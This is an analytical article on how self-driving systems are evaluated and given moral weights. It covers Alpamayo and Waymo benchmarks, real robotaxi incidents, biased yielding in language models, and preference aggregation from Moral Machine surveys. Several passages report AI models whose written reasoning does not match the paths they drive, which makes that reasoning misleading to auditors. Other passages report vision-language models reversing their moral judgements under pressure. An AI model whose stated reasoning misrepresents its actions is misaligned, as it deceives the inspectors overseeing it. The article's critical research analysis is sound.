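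In the Alpamayo system, a model trained on images and text receives pictures from several cameras and the car's recent motion. It writes out what matters in the scene and what the car should do about it. A second network then produces a path for about the next six seconds, as a series of accelerations and curves a tenth of a second apart. In road tests the whole process took 99 milliseconds, during which a car at 25 mph travels 1.1 metres.

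Nvidia trained on explanations that link a specific decision to evidence available when the decision was made. Earlier datasets contained vague advice to be cautious, irrelevant reasons such as sunny weather, and explanations that relied on later events in the video, which the driver could not have known about. Nvidia then used reinforcement learning to reward better reasoning and paths that matched that reasoning.

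Nvidia reports that in its own tests the system planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than a version that produced only a path. In simulation, it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. Reinforcement learning improved the agreement between its reasoning and its actions by 37%.

Wagner and colleagues tested several such models independently, including two later versions of Alpamayo. They recorded 1,000 unusual scenes over two years, with road closures, accidents, roadworks, bad weather and high-speed overtaking. A planned path scores 10 if it resembles an expert driver's, 7 if only its speed is wrong, 4 if it is reasonable but ignores the instruction, 1 if it leaves the road, and 0 if it leads to a crash. Jerky or winding paths lose up to two points. None of the models in the table had trained on these scenes.

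| Model | Reasons before acting | Planning score (out of 10) | Scenes where the path matched every stated action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epona | No | 2.74 | – |
| UniAD | No | 3.29 | – |
| DMAD | No | 3.52 | – |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 3.13 | 29% |
| OneVL | Yes | 3.91 | 39% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Yes | 4.69 | 16% |
| Alpamayo 2 | Yes | 5.06 | 14% |

Wagner and colleagues conclude that reasoning models cope better with rare scenes. Three of the four reasoning models did, but AutoVLA scored lower than two models that do not reason. The three models' better scores may come from their size or training data rather than their reasoning. When the researchers hid the written reasoning from the part of Alpamayo 2 that chooses the path, the model's score rose slightly, to 5.10. When they turned the text into nonsense, both versions of Alpamayo still produced largely sensible paths.

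The last column shows how often a model's path matched its written plan. In one example, the plan was to slow down and steer slightly left because the right side of the lane was closed, but the path went straight on at the same speed. The test is strict because a path can fail by missing just one of several stated actions. Alpamayo 2 matched 56% of individual actions. Nvidia's 37% improvement uses a different measure and an unstated starting point, so both results could be right.

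For eight of the ten reasoning models in the full study, the written plan was usually better than the path, and scores rose when the researchers converted the plan directly into steering and acceleration. The other two, the Alpamayo models, planned best of all, but their paths were better than their written plans.

Wagner and colleagues argue that written reasoning is therefore more trustworthy to audit than people assume. This seems doubtful when the audit is meant to check how a car treats people. An inspector might read "slowing because a child is near the kerb" and take it as evidence that the car gives children extra room. If the car's path hardly depends on the text, the car might slow just as much for an adult, or might not slow at all. The study could not have detected this, because its reference crashes were rear-end collisions and impacts with fixed objects such as signs and buildings,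 and none involved a pedestrian.

### Asking people to rate the path

Developers can also ask people which response was best, instead of copying what one driver did. Waymo's researchers did this for the rare scenes they had found in the company's logs. The dataset has 4,021 scenes, each 20 seconds long, and includes pedestrians stepping out from behind obstacles, cyclists losing control, and animals and furniture in the road.

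For each scene, a labeller picked the moment when the car had to decide what to do. A prediction model generated up to 64 possible paths, software reduced these to about a dozen varied ones, and labellers chose three to rate, at least one of which had to be good. Each path started with 10 points and lost two for each problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. Labellers could take off more if several problems occurred together.

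The Rater Feedback Score then compares a policy's path with the three rated ones, three seconds and five seconds ahead. If the policy's path stays within a set distance of a rated path, it receives that path's rating. Outside that distance, the score falls quickly:

score = rating × 0.1^(d − 1)

Here *d* is the policy's distance from the rated path divided by the distance allowed, calculated both sideways and lengthwise, with the larger result used. At 25 mph, the allowance after three seconds is 1 metre to the side and 4 metres forward or back. A policy that is then 1.2 metres to the side of a path with a perfect rating has d = 1.2, so it scores 10 × 0.1^0.2, or about 6.3, at that time. The method uses the best match among the three paths and averages the scores at the two times, and the final score cannot fall below 4.

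In the 2025 competition, the best published method, Poutine, scored 7.986. It reasons in words, and its developers used the Rater Feedback Score itself as the reward in reinforcement learning. AutoVLA, whose developers rewarded closeness to the recorded path, gained less from reinforcement learning and scored 7.556. *Action Emergence from Streaming Intent* (2026) reports 7.96 on a different set of scenes, where the previous best was 7.91. Xu and colleagues also found that people gave poor ratings to some methods that came very close to the recorded driver's path, so even in these tests, how people drive differs from what people judge to be good driving.

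The score would be a poor way to train a car to avoid harm if developers used it as the only reward. Suppose a child runs out and the best path stops one metre short of her. A policy that stops three metres further on hits her, but it scores the same as the best path because it is within the four metres allowed. The score also doesn't distinguish a very wrong path from an unusual one, because both get a 4. These flaws matter little for ranking research methods, which is what Waymo designed the score for.

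The five criteria also don't cover who was in danger. A near miss with a child and one with a lorry are both safety problems worth two points. Raters could easily add a criterion for vulnerable people, and a policy trained on their scores might then learn to leave such people more room. Training separate models on people's moral judgements is a larger step in the same direction.

### Odd events on real streets

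Cars already in service have met many events outside their training. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes involving driverless Waymos between August 2025 and March 2026 in which someone was hurt or an airbag opened. Other drivers caused most of them. When Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were nearly always too cautious or stopped in the wrong place.

A routing error sent a Waymo that was not cleared for motorways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane, about 30 metres beyond the entrance ramp. Four vehicles got around it, but after more than two minutes an SUV trying to do the same hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet to the road below. In Miami, roadworks brought another Waymo to the edge of its permitted area, where it sat diagonally across a motorway ramp for 45 minutes.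 Most human drivers would have seen at once that stopping was the dangerous choice. A rule to stop when in doubt fails on a motorway, even though it works on a quiet street.

In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars for the opposite error, after several had driven past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Roadworks are common, but their layout is different each time, so a policy may recognise cones and barriers well and still misjudge which part of the road a particular arrangement closes.

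School buses should have been easier, because American traffic law explicitly requires drivers to stop when a school bus stops with its red lights flashing. In December 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, wrote to Waymo that its cars had illegally passed stopped buses at least 19 times since the start of the school year. Five of these incidents came after Waymo said it had updated its software, according to FreightWaves' *Why Robotaxis Keep Failing While AV Trucks Take the Slow Road*. Elluswamy's 2026 talk included a passenger's video of a Tesla taxi in Houston waiting correctly while children got off a bus, but one success is little evidence of how often a system fails.

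The bus rule gives extra weight to vulnerable people without requiring anyone to estimate a child's age. The flashing lights signal to every driver that children may be crossing. A car that fails to respond to them puts children at greater risk, however well it detects a child in the road. The reports don't establish which part of Waymo's software was at fault, so they are not evidence against learned policies in particular. They show that a written law was not enough to prevent the failures, even though Waymo's separate checking layer is supposed to enforce it.

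### What remote staff can do

Driverless taxi companies employ people who can help a car from a distance. Waymo's staff respond to requests from the car and may suggest a route, but the car still drives itself. When Tesla launched its taxis in Austin in 2025, remote operators could watch a car and potentially intervene, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez. This help suits a car that has already stopped, for instance because it cannot determine whether a lane is closed.

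A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed the limits of relying on remote staff. Traffic lights went out across much of the city, and some Waymo cars stopped at junctions and added to the congestion until the company suspended its service. Waymo later explained that its cars treat an unlit signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. So many requests came in at once that some cars had to wait for an answer.

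If a company runs 1,000 cars and each needs one minute of help every five hours, it needs three or four people answering at any moment. If a power cut turns off the traffic lights and each car needs a minute of help every five minutes, the company needs 200 people. Human drivers also cause delays in a power cut, but each decides alone, without relying on shared staff. Cars running the same software can all hesitate and need help at the same time.

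Remote staff could not react in time to help the child who runs out from behind the van. Even if an operator were already watching and needed only three seconds to understand the scene and respond, a car at 25 mph would travel more than 33 metres in that time, and the child is 11 metres away. In such an emergency, any human judgement has to be built into the software beforehand. An operator could help only after a collision, for example by deciding whether the car should move.

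### Copied habits and biased yielding

If policies learn values from drivers, they could also learn drivers' faults. A Belgian road safety group, Johanna.be, tested Tesla's supervised Full Self-Driving in 2026. *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the system averaged 44 km/h in 55% of the 30 km/h zones. It repeatedly tried to overtake bicycles on streets where Belgian law forbids cars to do so, and the supervising driver sometimes had to stop it. Elsewhere, however, it often gave way to cyclists and pedestrians.

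In the test, the system displayed the wrong speed limit in 90% of the zones and never showed the right one on the six cycle streets. The car may have been following the wrong limit, which is a simpler explanation than that it was copying the many drivers who speed in such zones, although *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving* (Woodard, 2026) jokingly compares its driving to that of the reader's least favourite neighbour. Elluswamy has said that Tesla first released its software in China without any Chinese training data, as proof of how well it generalises. General driving skill may carry over to a new country better than knowledge of its local rules.

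Bias in yielding is a more serious worry, because American drivers in field studies stopped later for Black pedestrians. In September 2026 the car news site AutoSpies reported that self-driving cars consider race, age, disability and gender when braking. The text of its article, *UK Study Claims Autonomous Vehicles Consider Race, Age, Disabilities And Gender*, is the summary of a paper from King's College London. Another AutoSpies item raises the same problem without naming a study, and is probably based on the same paper.

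In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026), Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues at King's tested AI models rather than cars. These were general-purpose models that some research groups want to use for driving decisions. The researchers began with photographs of pedestrians about to cross and had a model describe each scene. They removed any mention of the person's identity, which left 3,157 descriptions, and then added one characteristic at a time. A language model decided whether the car should stop in each version, so any difference between its decisions for two versions of a scene could come only from the added words.

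Three of the four language models stopped nearly every time. The fourth, Qwen-3, stopped for 61% of pedestrians described as female and 92% of those whose gender was not mentioned. All four stopped least often for people described as paralysed, and Qwen-3 stopped for only 10% of them. The wording may partly explain that result, since "paralysed" could imply that the person is not about to walk across the road. GPT-4o, the largest model in the test, showed only small differences between descriptions.

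Models that work from photographs needed a different test, because no two photographs differ only in the pedestrian's identity. Yoldas and colleagues selected scenes where the model itself classified the person as intending to cross and the car as needing to stop. They then compared the model's driving decisions with its classifications of the person's identity. One model stopped for 7% of the people it classified as fair-skinned and none of those it classified as dark-skinned. Another stopped for about 20% of the people it classified as Black and 10% of those it classified as White. None of the models seems fit to drive, because they rarely stopped even in scenes they had classified as requiring it. The researchers acknowledge that other features of the scene could also explain some of the differences.

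These results do not fully support the word "inherit" in the title. Some of the models' biases resemble those of American drivers, but others are the opposite. In the study with canes, drivers yielded sooner to people who seemed disabled, whereas most of the language models stopped less often for disabled people. The models learned from general text and pictures, so their biases probably did not come from watching people drive.

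A policy trained on recordings of drivers could learn such a bias more directly, because the cameras record the person at the crossing. They do not record the child in the back seat, so the policy may copy drivers' prejudices without learning the concern for passengers that some people want it to have.

Training can even enlarge the bias. Suppose drivers stop for 60% of pedestrians in one group and 45% in another. A policy that estimates these probabilities correctly, and stops whenever stopping is more likely, will always stop for the first group and never for the second. Yoldas and colleagues used the same rule, taking whichever answer a model assigned the higher probability, so some of the larger differences they found may reflect small differences in probability.

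The researchers suggest removing information about identity before a model decides, because most models stopped more often without it. This is feasible with a text description but much harder with an end-to-end policy, which receives the camera images directly. Developers could instead test for the bias, as testers could for age, using pairs of simulated scenes that differ only in the pedestrian's skin colour or use of a cane. No company appears to have published such a test of the policy in its cars.

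## Learning moral weights from human judgements

The people who rated driving paths for Waymo had no category for who was in danger. Other researchers have fitted models to people's choices about whom to save, which give each kind of person a number that a car could use. These models predict many of the choices people make in surveys. But a single set of numbers hides disagreement between people, and there seems to be no published test of whether using such numbers would change how a car drives.

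### From choices to weights

Suppose people compare two collision outcomes with different survivors. A preference model gives each outcome a score, called its utility, by adding up a weight for every relevant feature of the people saved. The logistic formula given earlier for the Osnabrück drivers then turns the difference between the two scores into the probability that someone prefers one outcome to the other. Statisticians often call this formula the Bradley–Terry model.

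In an invented example, each life saved adds 0.8 to an option's score, and a child's life adds a further 0.5. A car can save either two adult pedestrians or one child passenger. Saving the pedestrians scores 1.6 and saving the child scores 1.3, so the model predicts a 57% probability that a person would choose to save the pedestrians. If people also favour passengers, with a weight of 0.6, the child's score rises to 1.9 and the probability falls to 43%.

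Researchers infer the weights from people's answers. If 69% of people would save two adults rather than one, the weight of a life is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.69/0.31), or 0.8. If 62% would save a child rather than an adult, the extra weight for a child is ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.5. Real surveys vary several features at once, so a computer searches for the weights that make the recorded answers most probable.

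The size of a weight also depends on how consistently people answer. If they answered more consistently, the weights for a child and an adult might both double, but a child would still count for as much as 1.6 adults. The probabilities do not show relative worth either. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* that a 90% preference for a young patient over an old one does not make the young patient nine times as valuable.

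A car would normally choose the outcome with the higher score, so it would save the two pedestrians in every such collision, although the model predicts that 43% of answers would favour the other outcome.

In the opening case, the child in the road would score 1.3, the child in the back seat 1.9, and the cyclist, if an adult, 0.8. The car would put its own passenger first, as a parent might. EU law forbids both this preference and the extra weight for children. Weights learned from the Moral Machine could not cover cyclists or anyone's vulnerability, because the experiment tested neither.

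Adding up weights may also be too simple. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019) describes a model of Moral Machine choices that began with such a sum and then added two moral principles, because psychologists have found that people also reason from principles. The researchers compared this model with a neural network that could give the same girl a different value depending on which side of the dilemma she was on.

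### One model for many people

Noothigattu and colleagues used 18.3 million comparisons from 1.3 million Moral Machine visitors to design a system that a car could consult. They fitted a separate set of weights to each visitor, using a normal distribution instead of the logistic one, which makes little difference once the weights are rescaled. They then combined these weights into one summary model in advance, because a car could not evaluate 1.3 million models in a split second. In an emergency, the car would score only the options it faced. It would do this only if every technical way of avoiding the dilemma had failed and the law did not determine the choice.

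Different voting rules can pick different winners from the same votes, so the designers of such a system would normally have to defend their choice of rule. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that all the common voting rules accept the highest-scoring option in a summary model of this kind, because any ranking that puts a higher-scoring option above a lower-scoring one is at least as likely as the same ranking with the two swapped. The car can therefore satisfy any of these rules by adding up the weights and choosing the option with the highest score.

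However, the proof applies to the votes that the summary model implies, and real visitors might have voted differently. Noothigattu and colleagues wanted the summary to match the visitors' combined rankings as closely as possible, but they found no straightforward way to calculate this and worked with utilities instead. If one visitor gives children an extra weight of 2.0 and two others give them minus 0.5, the average is about plus 0.3, so the car favours the child although two of the three visitors would not. Visitors who answer very consistently get larger weights, so they count for more in a simple average.

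Another problem is that each visitor makes few comparisons. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest collecting a few dozen per person, but their data contain an average of 14. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) uses a model with 18 weights for each person, covering features such as being young, old or a doctor, and 13 answers are too few to determine them all.

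Kim and colleagues therefore used a hierarchical model, which assumes that each person's weights vary around an average for their group, such as a country. The model estimates the group's weights and the individuals' weights together. Suppose the group's average extra weight for a child is 0.5, and people typically differ from it by 0.4. One woman's few answers, taken alone, give an estimate of 1.3, with a standard error of 0.8. The best estimate for her is 0.66, only a fifth of the way from the group's average to 1.3. More answers from her would move the estimate closer to 1.3. The model can also estimate correlations between weights, so that an answer about a baby helps to predict one about a pregnant woman.

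To test the model, Kim and colleagues used people's first eight answers to predict their other five. The predictions improved as the group grew from 4 people to 128. A model that treated every person separately did not improve, because it could not use one person's answers to predict another's. In a separate sample of 1,727 Americans, visitors took longer over dilemmas that the model rated as close to even, which suggests that the model captures something about how hard a choice feels. Kim and colleagues did not try to combine the individual weights into one decision for a car, but pointed to the voting system for that step.

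### How averaging treats minorities

A minority with 30% of the votes might expect to get its way in about 30% of disputes. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, showed that it gets less when a system averages people's weights, even if everyone answers honestly. They imagined a population of two groups whose members all agree with one another. Each group's weights can be drawn as an arrow, and two groups that agree on most dilemmas have arrows pointing in similar directions. The average arrow lies between the two, but closer to the majority's than the size of the groups would suggest. Their formulas give these results for a minority of 30%:

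| Share of all dilemmas on which the groups agree | Share of disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|
| 83% | 30% |
| 50% | 26% |
| 17% | 13% |

The minority therefore loses most when its views are furthest from the majority's. This could matter for a company that sells the same car everywhere, since the preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Moral Machine's Eastern cluster than in the others. Training one model on everyone's pooled answers may not help, because in a small experiment on dilemmas where countries disagreed, *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) found signs that a pooled model leaned toward the most popular opinion.

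Averaging also gives people a reason to exaggerate. If the majority knows that the minority's answers will pull the average toward protecting passengers, it can overstate its concern for pedestrians to cancel the effect. Feffer and colleagues found that the groups' answers do not always settle into a stable pattern, but when they do, the majority wins every dispute. Moral Machine visitors had little reason to exaggerate because no car was going to use their answers. People might have a reason if a regulator announced that it would set moral weights by survey.

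One alternative is to draw a person at random and follow that person's preferences. A 30% minority would then win 30% of disputes on average, and nobody would gain by exaggerating. But the draw could lead to different people dying in two identical collisions, which would be difficult to defend in court. Feffer and colleagues also discuss using medians, which are harder to manipulate than averages.

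Counting votes more fairly would not show that the result is right. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) points out that the designers of one such voting system called its decisions "credible", which is not the same as calling them ethical.

### The Ethical Decision Head

*The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a small neural network that takes over from a car's normal software when braking can no longer prevent a collision. The network can keep the car on course, swerve left or swerve right. The researchers trained it with human feedback and concluded that it had learned ethics as people practise it, but their evidence is too weak to support this conclusion.

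The researchers wrote 200 scenarios, using 160 for training and 40 for testing. Each was a list of 40 numbers, including the car's speed, how many passengers it carried and how many pedestrians were in each of the three directions the car could take, so the network did not have to detect people itself. A rule book gave each scenario a utilitarian answer, the action that would hit the fewest pedestrians. That answer was to stay on course in 60 scenarios, swerve left in 100 and swerve right in 40.

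The rule book also gave each scenario a Kantian answer, which was always to stay on course. The network learned this answer reliably, but it could have done so without using any information about the scenarios. Mbrice and colleagues treat the result only as a check that their training software worked.

The human feedback came from two people at a college who had never formally studied these ethical theories. For each pair of simulated responses, they chose the more ethical one. A reward model learned from these choices, using the logistic formula above. The network then trained on the sum of 0.3 times a hand-written safety reward and 0.7 times the reward model's score. An action that scored +1 on the safety reward and −1 on the reward model would total −0.4, so the raters' preferences would usually outweigh the safety reward when the two conflicted.

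After two million training steps, the network gave the utilitarian answer in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%). When the researchers then trained it without human feedback, using only the hand-written reward, its accuracy peaked at 90.3%. They believed the raters had rewarded self-sacrifice over saving the most people, and that the network had learned this preference from them.

The two percentages probably come from different scenarios. Mbrice and colleagues call the 42.5% a test accuracy, but the 90.3% is the highest point on a training curve. The 90.3% cannot be a simple score on the test set, because 36 correct answers out of 40 would be 90% and 37 would be 92.5%. No whole number of correct answers out of 160 or 200 gives 90.3% either. It would fit 1,849 correct decisions in one training batch of 2,048, although they do not explain how they calculated it. Peak accuracy during training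 is usually higher than final accuracy on new scenarios, so some of the 48-point gap may not be due to human feedback.

The lower figure is also imprecise, because 17 correct answers in 40 scenarios is compatible with a true accuracy of about 29% to 58%. A program that always swerved left would have been right in half of the full set.

The network trained on human feedback swerved right in some of the 200 scenarios but never left. Mbrice and colleagues suggest that the raters preferred inaction or self-sacrifice to redirecting harm. But a dislike of redirecting harm should apply equally to both directions, unless swerving right usually meant sacrificing the passenger, which they do not show.

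Overfitting could explain the result instead. A model overfits when it learns accidental patterns in its training data that do not carry over to new cases. In one graph caption, the researchers attribute the outcome to the reward model overfitting to noise in the raters' preferences. To limit this problem, they had already reduced how often they updated the reward model. In their discussion, however, they deny that the self-sacrifice was an artefact of the model failing.

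Mbrice and colleagues could have tested the two explanations by setting aside some of the raters' comparisons and checking whether the reward model predicted them, but they report no such check. If the model did predict them, and the raters preferred the network's choices, the low score would reflect a real disagreement between the raters and the rule book. Overfitting seems the more likely explanation for now, because it can account for a network that swerves only to the right.

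Even if the researchers are right about the raters, the finding concerns two people, as they acknowledge. The higher accuracy without human feedback is unsurprising. It shows that a network can learn to minimise casualties when it receives the numbers and a reward for choosing well.

### Weights from Dutch students

Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, used more participants and a simpler model, which they call an ethical goal function. They recruited 89 people on a Dutch university campus, most of them students, and analysed the answers of 87. Each participant considered 24 written dilemmas and chose between two actions by a car, or neither. The actions differed in six ways:

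- physical harm
- psychological harm
- how far the victim was to blame
- how much of a full life the victim had already lived
- whether the car broke the law
- environmental damage

The model first compares physical harm. If one action causes at most a minor injury and the other causes a serious injury or death, it picks the first. It uses the weights only when both actions cause at most a minor injury or both cause a serious injury or death. When tested on answers that weren't used to fit them, the weights predicted 63.8% of choices between the two actions, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy ranged from 57.5% to 66.6% depending on which answers the researchers left out.

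No model that gives everyone the same weights could have predicted close to 100% of the participants' choices, because the participants disagreed with one another. Gros and colleagues measured their agreement at 0.29, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If participants chose the two actions about equally often overall, the majority on a dilemma included, on average, at most about 77% of them, and a model that always sided with the majority would be right no more often than that.

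Some of the weights look strange when combined. In the first version of the model for life-threatening dilemmas, a serious injury has a weight of +0.46, a death −0.70, and a severe breach of the law by the car −1.87. A lawful action that kills someone therefore scores −0.70, while one that severely breaches the law and causes a serious injury scores −1.41. Other things being equal, the model predicts that people would choose the lawful but fatal action about 67% of the time. Yet every participant said afterwards that a car should always consider physical harm, and only 13% said the same about legality.

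The participants probably did not hold that view. Many of the estimated weights were so strongly correlated that the data could not separate them, and Gros and colleagues removed or merged several before calculating the 63.8%. But an engineer who copied the first set of weights into a planner would have built a car that might kill someone to avoid breaking a traffic rule. A set of weights can predict more than half of people's choices and still include some that those people would reject.

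### Whether people would give the same answer twice

A preference model cannot show why 57% of answers favour the two pedestrians. Perhaps 57 people in 100 would always save them and the other 43 never would, or perhaps all 100 are unsure and each would save them 57% of the time. Researchers could find out by asking everyone the same question again later. Everyone would repeat their answer in the first case, but only about 51% would in the second (0.57² + 0.43²).

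A car's designers would need to know whether people firmly disagree or are mostly unsure. A vote or a law could settle a firm disagreement. But if most people are unsure, there is hardly a preference to learn, and the car would be enforcing nearly random choices.

Gros and colleagues included a repeated dilemma in their survey, but the consistency figures they report don't measure whether participants answered it the same way both times. For example, participants switched between the first and second option in 56% of consecutive dilemmas, which shows only that they were not pressing the same button each time. Some participants said they might answer differently if they saw the same dilemma again. Only 8% were very confident in their decisions, while 66% were somewhat confident, and one wrote that seeing the situation would have helped.

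Even occasional changes of mind limit how accurately any model can predict people's answers. If people give the same answer 85% of the time when asked the same question again, and every answer has the same small chance of being a slip, that chance is about 8%. A model that captured each person's real preferences perfectly would then predict only about 92% of their answers.

Weights can also change with the options participants are given. Applying the logistic formula to Bigman and Gray's forced choices between men and women gives a weight of about 2.0 for being a woman. When participants could choose equal treatment instead, nearly all did, which implies a weight of roughly zero. An engineer with only the forced-choice data could not detect this preference for equal treatment.

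### Asking a language model instead

Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including arguments about who should be saved, so they might supply moral weights without a new survey. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) tested 75 model configurations on up to 10,000 written dilemmas built from the Moral Machine's nine attributes. The models ranged from 270 million to about a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network.

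Takemoto calculated the effect of each attribute on a model's choices, as the Moral Machine researchers had done for people, and then measured the distance between the two sets of nine effects:

distance = √(sum of the squared differences)

If a model matched people on eight attributes but had an effect of 0.19 for age where people had 0.49, its distance would be 0.30. Larger models were generally closer to people, with a tenfold increase in size reducing the distance by about 21% on average. At that rate, halving the distance would take a model roughly a thousand times as large. Size explained about half of the variation between models, though Takemoto had to rely on published estimates of size for commercial models. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer to people, especially the smaller ones.

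A smaller distance from the human answers is not necessarily an improvement. Those answers include a preference for saving people of higher social status, and a model that moved closer to that preference would score better, even though most of Bigman and Gray's participants did not want a car to have it. Takemoto also notes that the human data come mostly from Western countries, and that nobody has yet established whether a smaller distance means better judgement in practice.

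Developers can also try to train particular preferences into a language model. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, one to pursue its own interest and the other to balance this against a Kantian test of what would happen if everyone acted the same way. The training examples were computed solutions to economic games such as the prisoner's dilemma, not human answers to moral questions. The researchers then asked both versions and the original GPT-4o questions from the American surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues, with 200 separate runs for each survey. They had to add an instruction that the questions were hypothetical, because the models had often refused to answer.

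All three versions said every time that the car should sacrifice one passenger to save ten pedestrians, whereas 74% to 79% of people had agreed, depending on who the passenger was. The versions differed more when the question was which car they would buy:

| Average likelihood of buying (0–100) | Original GPT-4o | Self-interested version | Moral version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car that saves the most lives, co-worker on board | 71 | 88 | 67 |
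| Car that saves the most lives, relative on board | 66 | 20 | 66 |
| Car that protects its passengers, relative on board | 14 | 0 | 7 |

The moral version treated relatives and co-workers almost identically. The self-interested version scored the life-saving car much lower on willingness to buy when a relative was on board, which resembles partiality. But it gave a zero to the car that protects its passengers, which a self-interested buyer should want. People in the original survey were more likely to buy the protective car than the life-saving one, and none of the three versions reproduced that preference.

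The answers behind the average of 20 also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 40. A model that answered 0 in four runs out of five and 100 in the fifth would produce the same average and standard deviation. A car that consulted such a model once in an emergency could get either answer.

Models that take pictures as well as text can change their moral judgements under pressure. In *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 such models on photographs of general moral situations, not driving. They then tried to change each judgement without changing the morally relevant facts, for instance by repeatedly telling the model it was wrong. On average, the models reversed 40% of their judgements.

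The most effective methods of reversing the model's judgements were arguing with it or writing the start of its answer, neither of which would happen to a car on the road. Changes to the image had less effect but are closer to what a car might meet. Misleading text reversed about a quarter of judgements, and a simple symbol such as a tick or cross reversed about 12%. Roads are full of text and symbols on signs, adverts and vans. The study doesn't show that these would mislead a driving model, but a developer would need to check before using one.

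### From an answer to a manoeuvre

In *Integrating Human and AI Preferences in Autonomous Vehicles*, a patent application that Texas State University filed in November 2025, Rathore and Griffith (2026) propose using people's moral judgements to control a car's steering and brakes. Their method applies the Bradley–Terry model to Moral Machine choices and converts the results into a reward. A software agent trains on that reward, and the car then carries out the action the agent selects. In one version, a language model also simulates moral reasoning, accounting for how preferences differ between demographic groups.

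The application was published in May 2026. Publication does not show that a patent office has accepted the claims, or that anyone has built the system or put it in a car.

A car also has to work out facts that a written dilemma would supply, such as who is on each side and whether they would die if hit. In the opening case, the car has to detect a child half hidden by a van and estimate where the child is going. A language model that always chose to save the child would be no help if the car's cameras missed the child or if the model took two seconds to answer.

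The outputs also differ, because the answer to a dilemma is a choice between two options, while a driving policy has to produce a path, with a particular amount of braking and steering at each moment. Many paths fit the answer "save the child", including some that brake too late. In the tests by Wagner and colleagues, models often produced paths that didn't match what they had just written about the road ahead. A model's answers to a questionnaire are even weaker evidence of how it would drive than its descriptions of the road.

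Conversely, a policy with no moral weights could protect children well by slowing down early and braking hard for everyone, but it might give poor answers in a survey, if it could answer one. Takemoto's distance would rank it below a model whose answers matched people's preferences but which could not keep a car in its lane.

Researchers could test whether moral weights affect driving by training two copies of the same driving policy, one with the weights in its reward and one without, and running both through the same simulated emergencies. They would have to compare the paths the cars take and the resulting injuries, not the policies' written output. The two copies might drive identically almost all the time, because weights learned from judgements about unavoidable deaths make a difference only when every path is likely to hurt someone. Researchers would therefore need many such emergencies,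 with realistic uncertainty about who is in the road and how badly an impact would hurt them.

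## Weighing people by explicit formula

Engineers can write moral weights into a planner as a formula instead of learning them from people's answers, or they can replace the weights with a set of duties that the car owes to everyone on the road. Either way, somebody has to choose the numbers, and small changes in them can change who bears the risk.

### Whether the choice ever arises

Some people in the industry think a well-designed car would never need such a formula. According to Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir*, David Twohig, who used to work for Waymo, argued in August 2026 that the trolley problem is a myth because, in theory, a self-driving car could never end up unable to prevent an accident.

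That could be true only of a car that drove very slowly near anything that might hide a person. Suppose a car starts braking 0.2 seconds after a child appears and slows at 8 metres per second squared. At 25 mph it needs about 10 metres to stop, so it would stop just short of a child who ran out 11 metres ahead. To stop for a child who ran out 5 metres ahead, it could be going no faster than about 17 mph. The Waymo taxi in Santa Monica was going at about that speed, and it hit a child. *Un robotaxi Waymo renverse un enfant près d'une école primaire* (2026) reports Waymo's statement that the taxi detected the child as soon as the child began to emerge from behind the stopped vehicle.

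Twohig's argument is stronger if he means only that cars rarely have to choose between victims. The reports give no indication that the Santa Monica taxi had to make such a choice, and braking hard was right however one weighs the people involved.

Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, makes a more careful version of the objection. The tram driver makes one decision and knows what will follow, whereas a car makes a long series of decisions from incomplete sensor data and can only estimate how likely each result is. Roff expects most self-driving cars to use a partially observed Markov decision process, in which the car keeps a running estimate of what is happening around it and picks the action with the best expected total of present and future rewards. To teach such a car to solve trolley problems, engineers would have to train it on hundreds or thousands of them and specify the right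 answers beforehand, but philosophers have not agreed on those answers. She still thinks the software involves moral decisions, which lie in the objectives that engineers set and in how the system trades one against another.

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan argue in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (2019) that those decisions affect ordinary driving too. When a car travels between a truck and a cyclist, moving away from the cyclist brings it closer to the truck, so every position in the lane, including the middle, divides the risk between people in some way. Krügel and Uhl's participants made this kind of choice when they placed a car between two other road users. The effect on one trip is tiny, but a manufacturer chooses for a whole fleet. If moving 20 centimetres toward the truck cut the chance of hitting the cyclist by one in ten million per pass, and the fleet passed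 cyclists 100 million times a year, it would hit ten fewer cyclists a year, but its passengers would be in more collisions with trucks.

### A planner that calculates everyone's risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, published a planner that makes this division explicit. It repeats four steps:

1. Generate many possible paths and estimate the risk that each one creates for every road user.
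2. Sort the paths into four levels of validity and keep only those in the highest level that contains any.
3. Calculate a cost for each remaining path.
4. Follow the cheapest path for one time step, then plan again.

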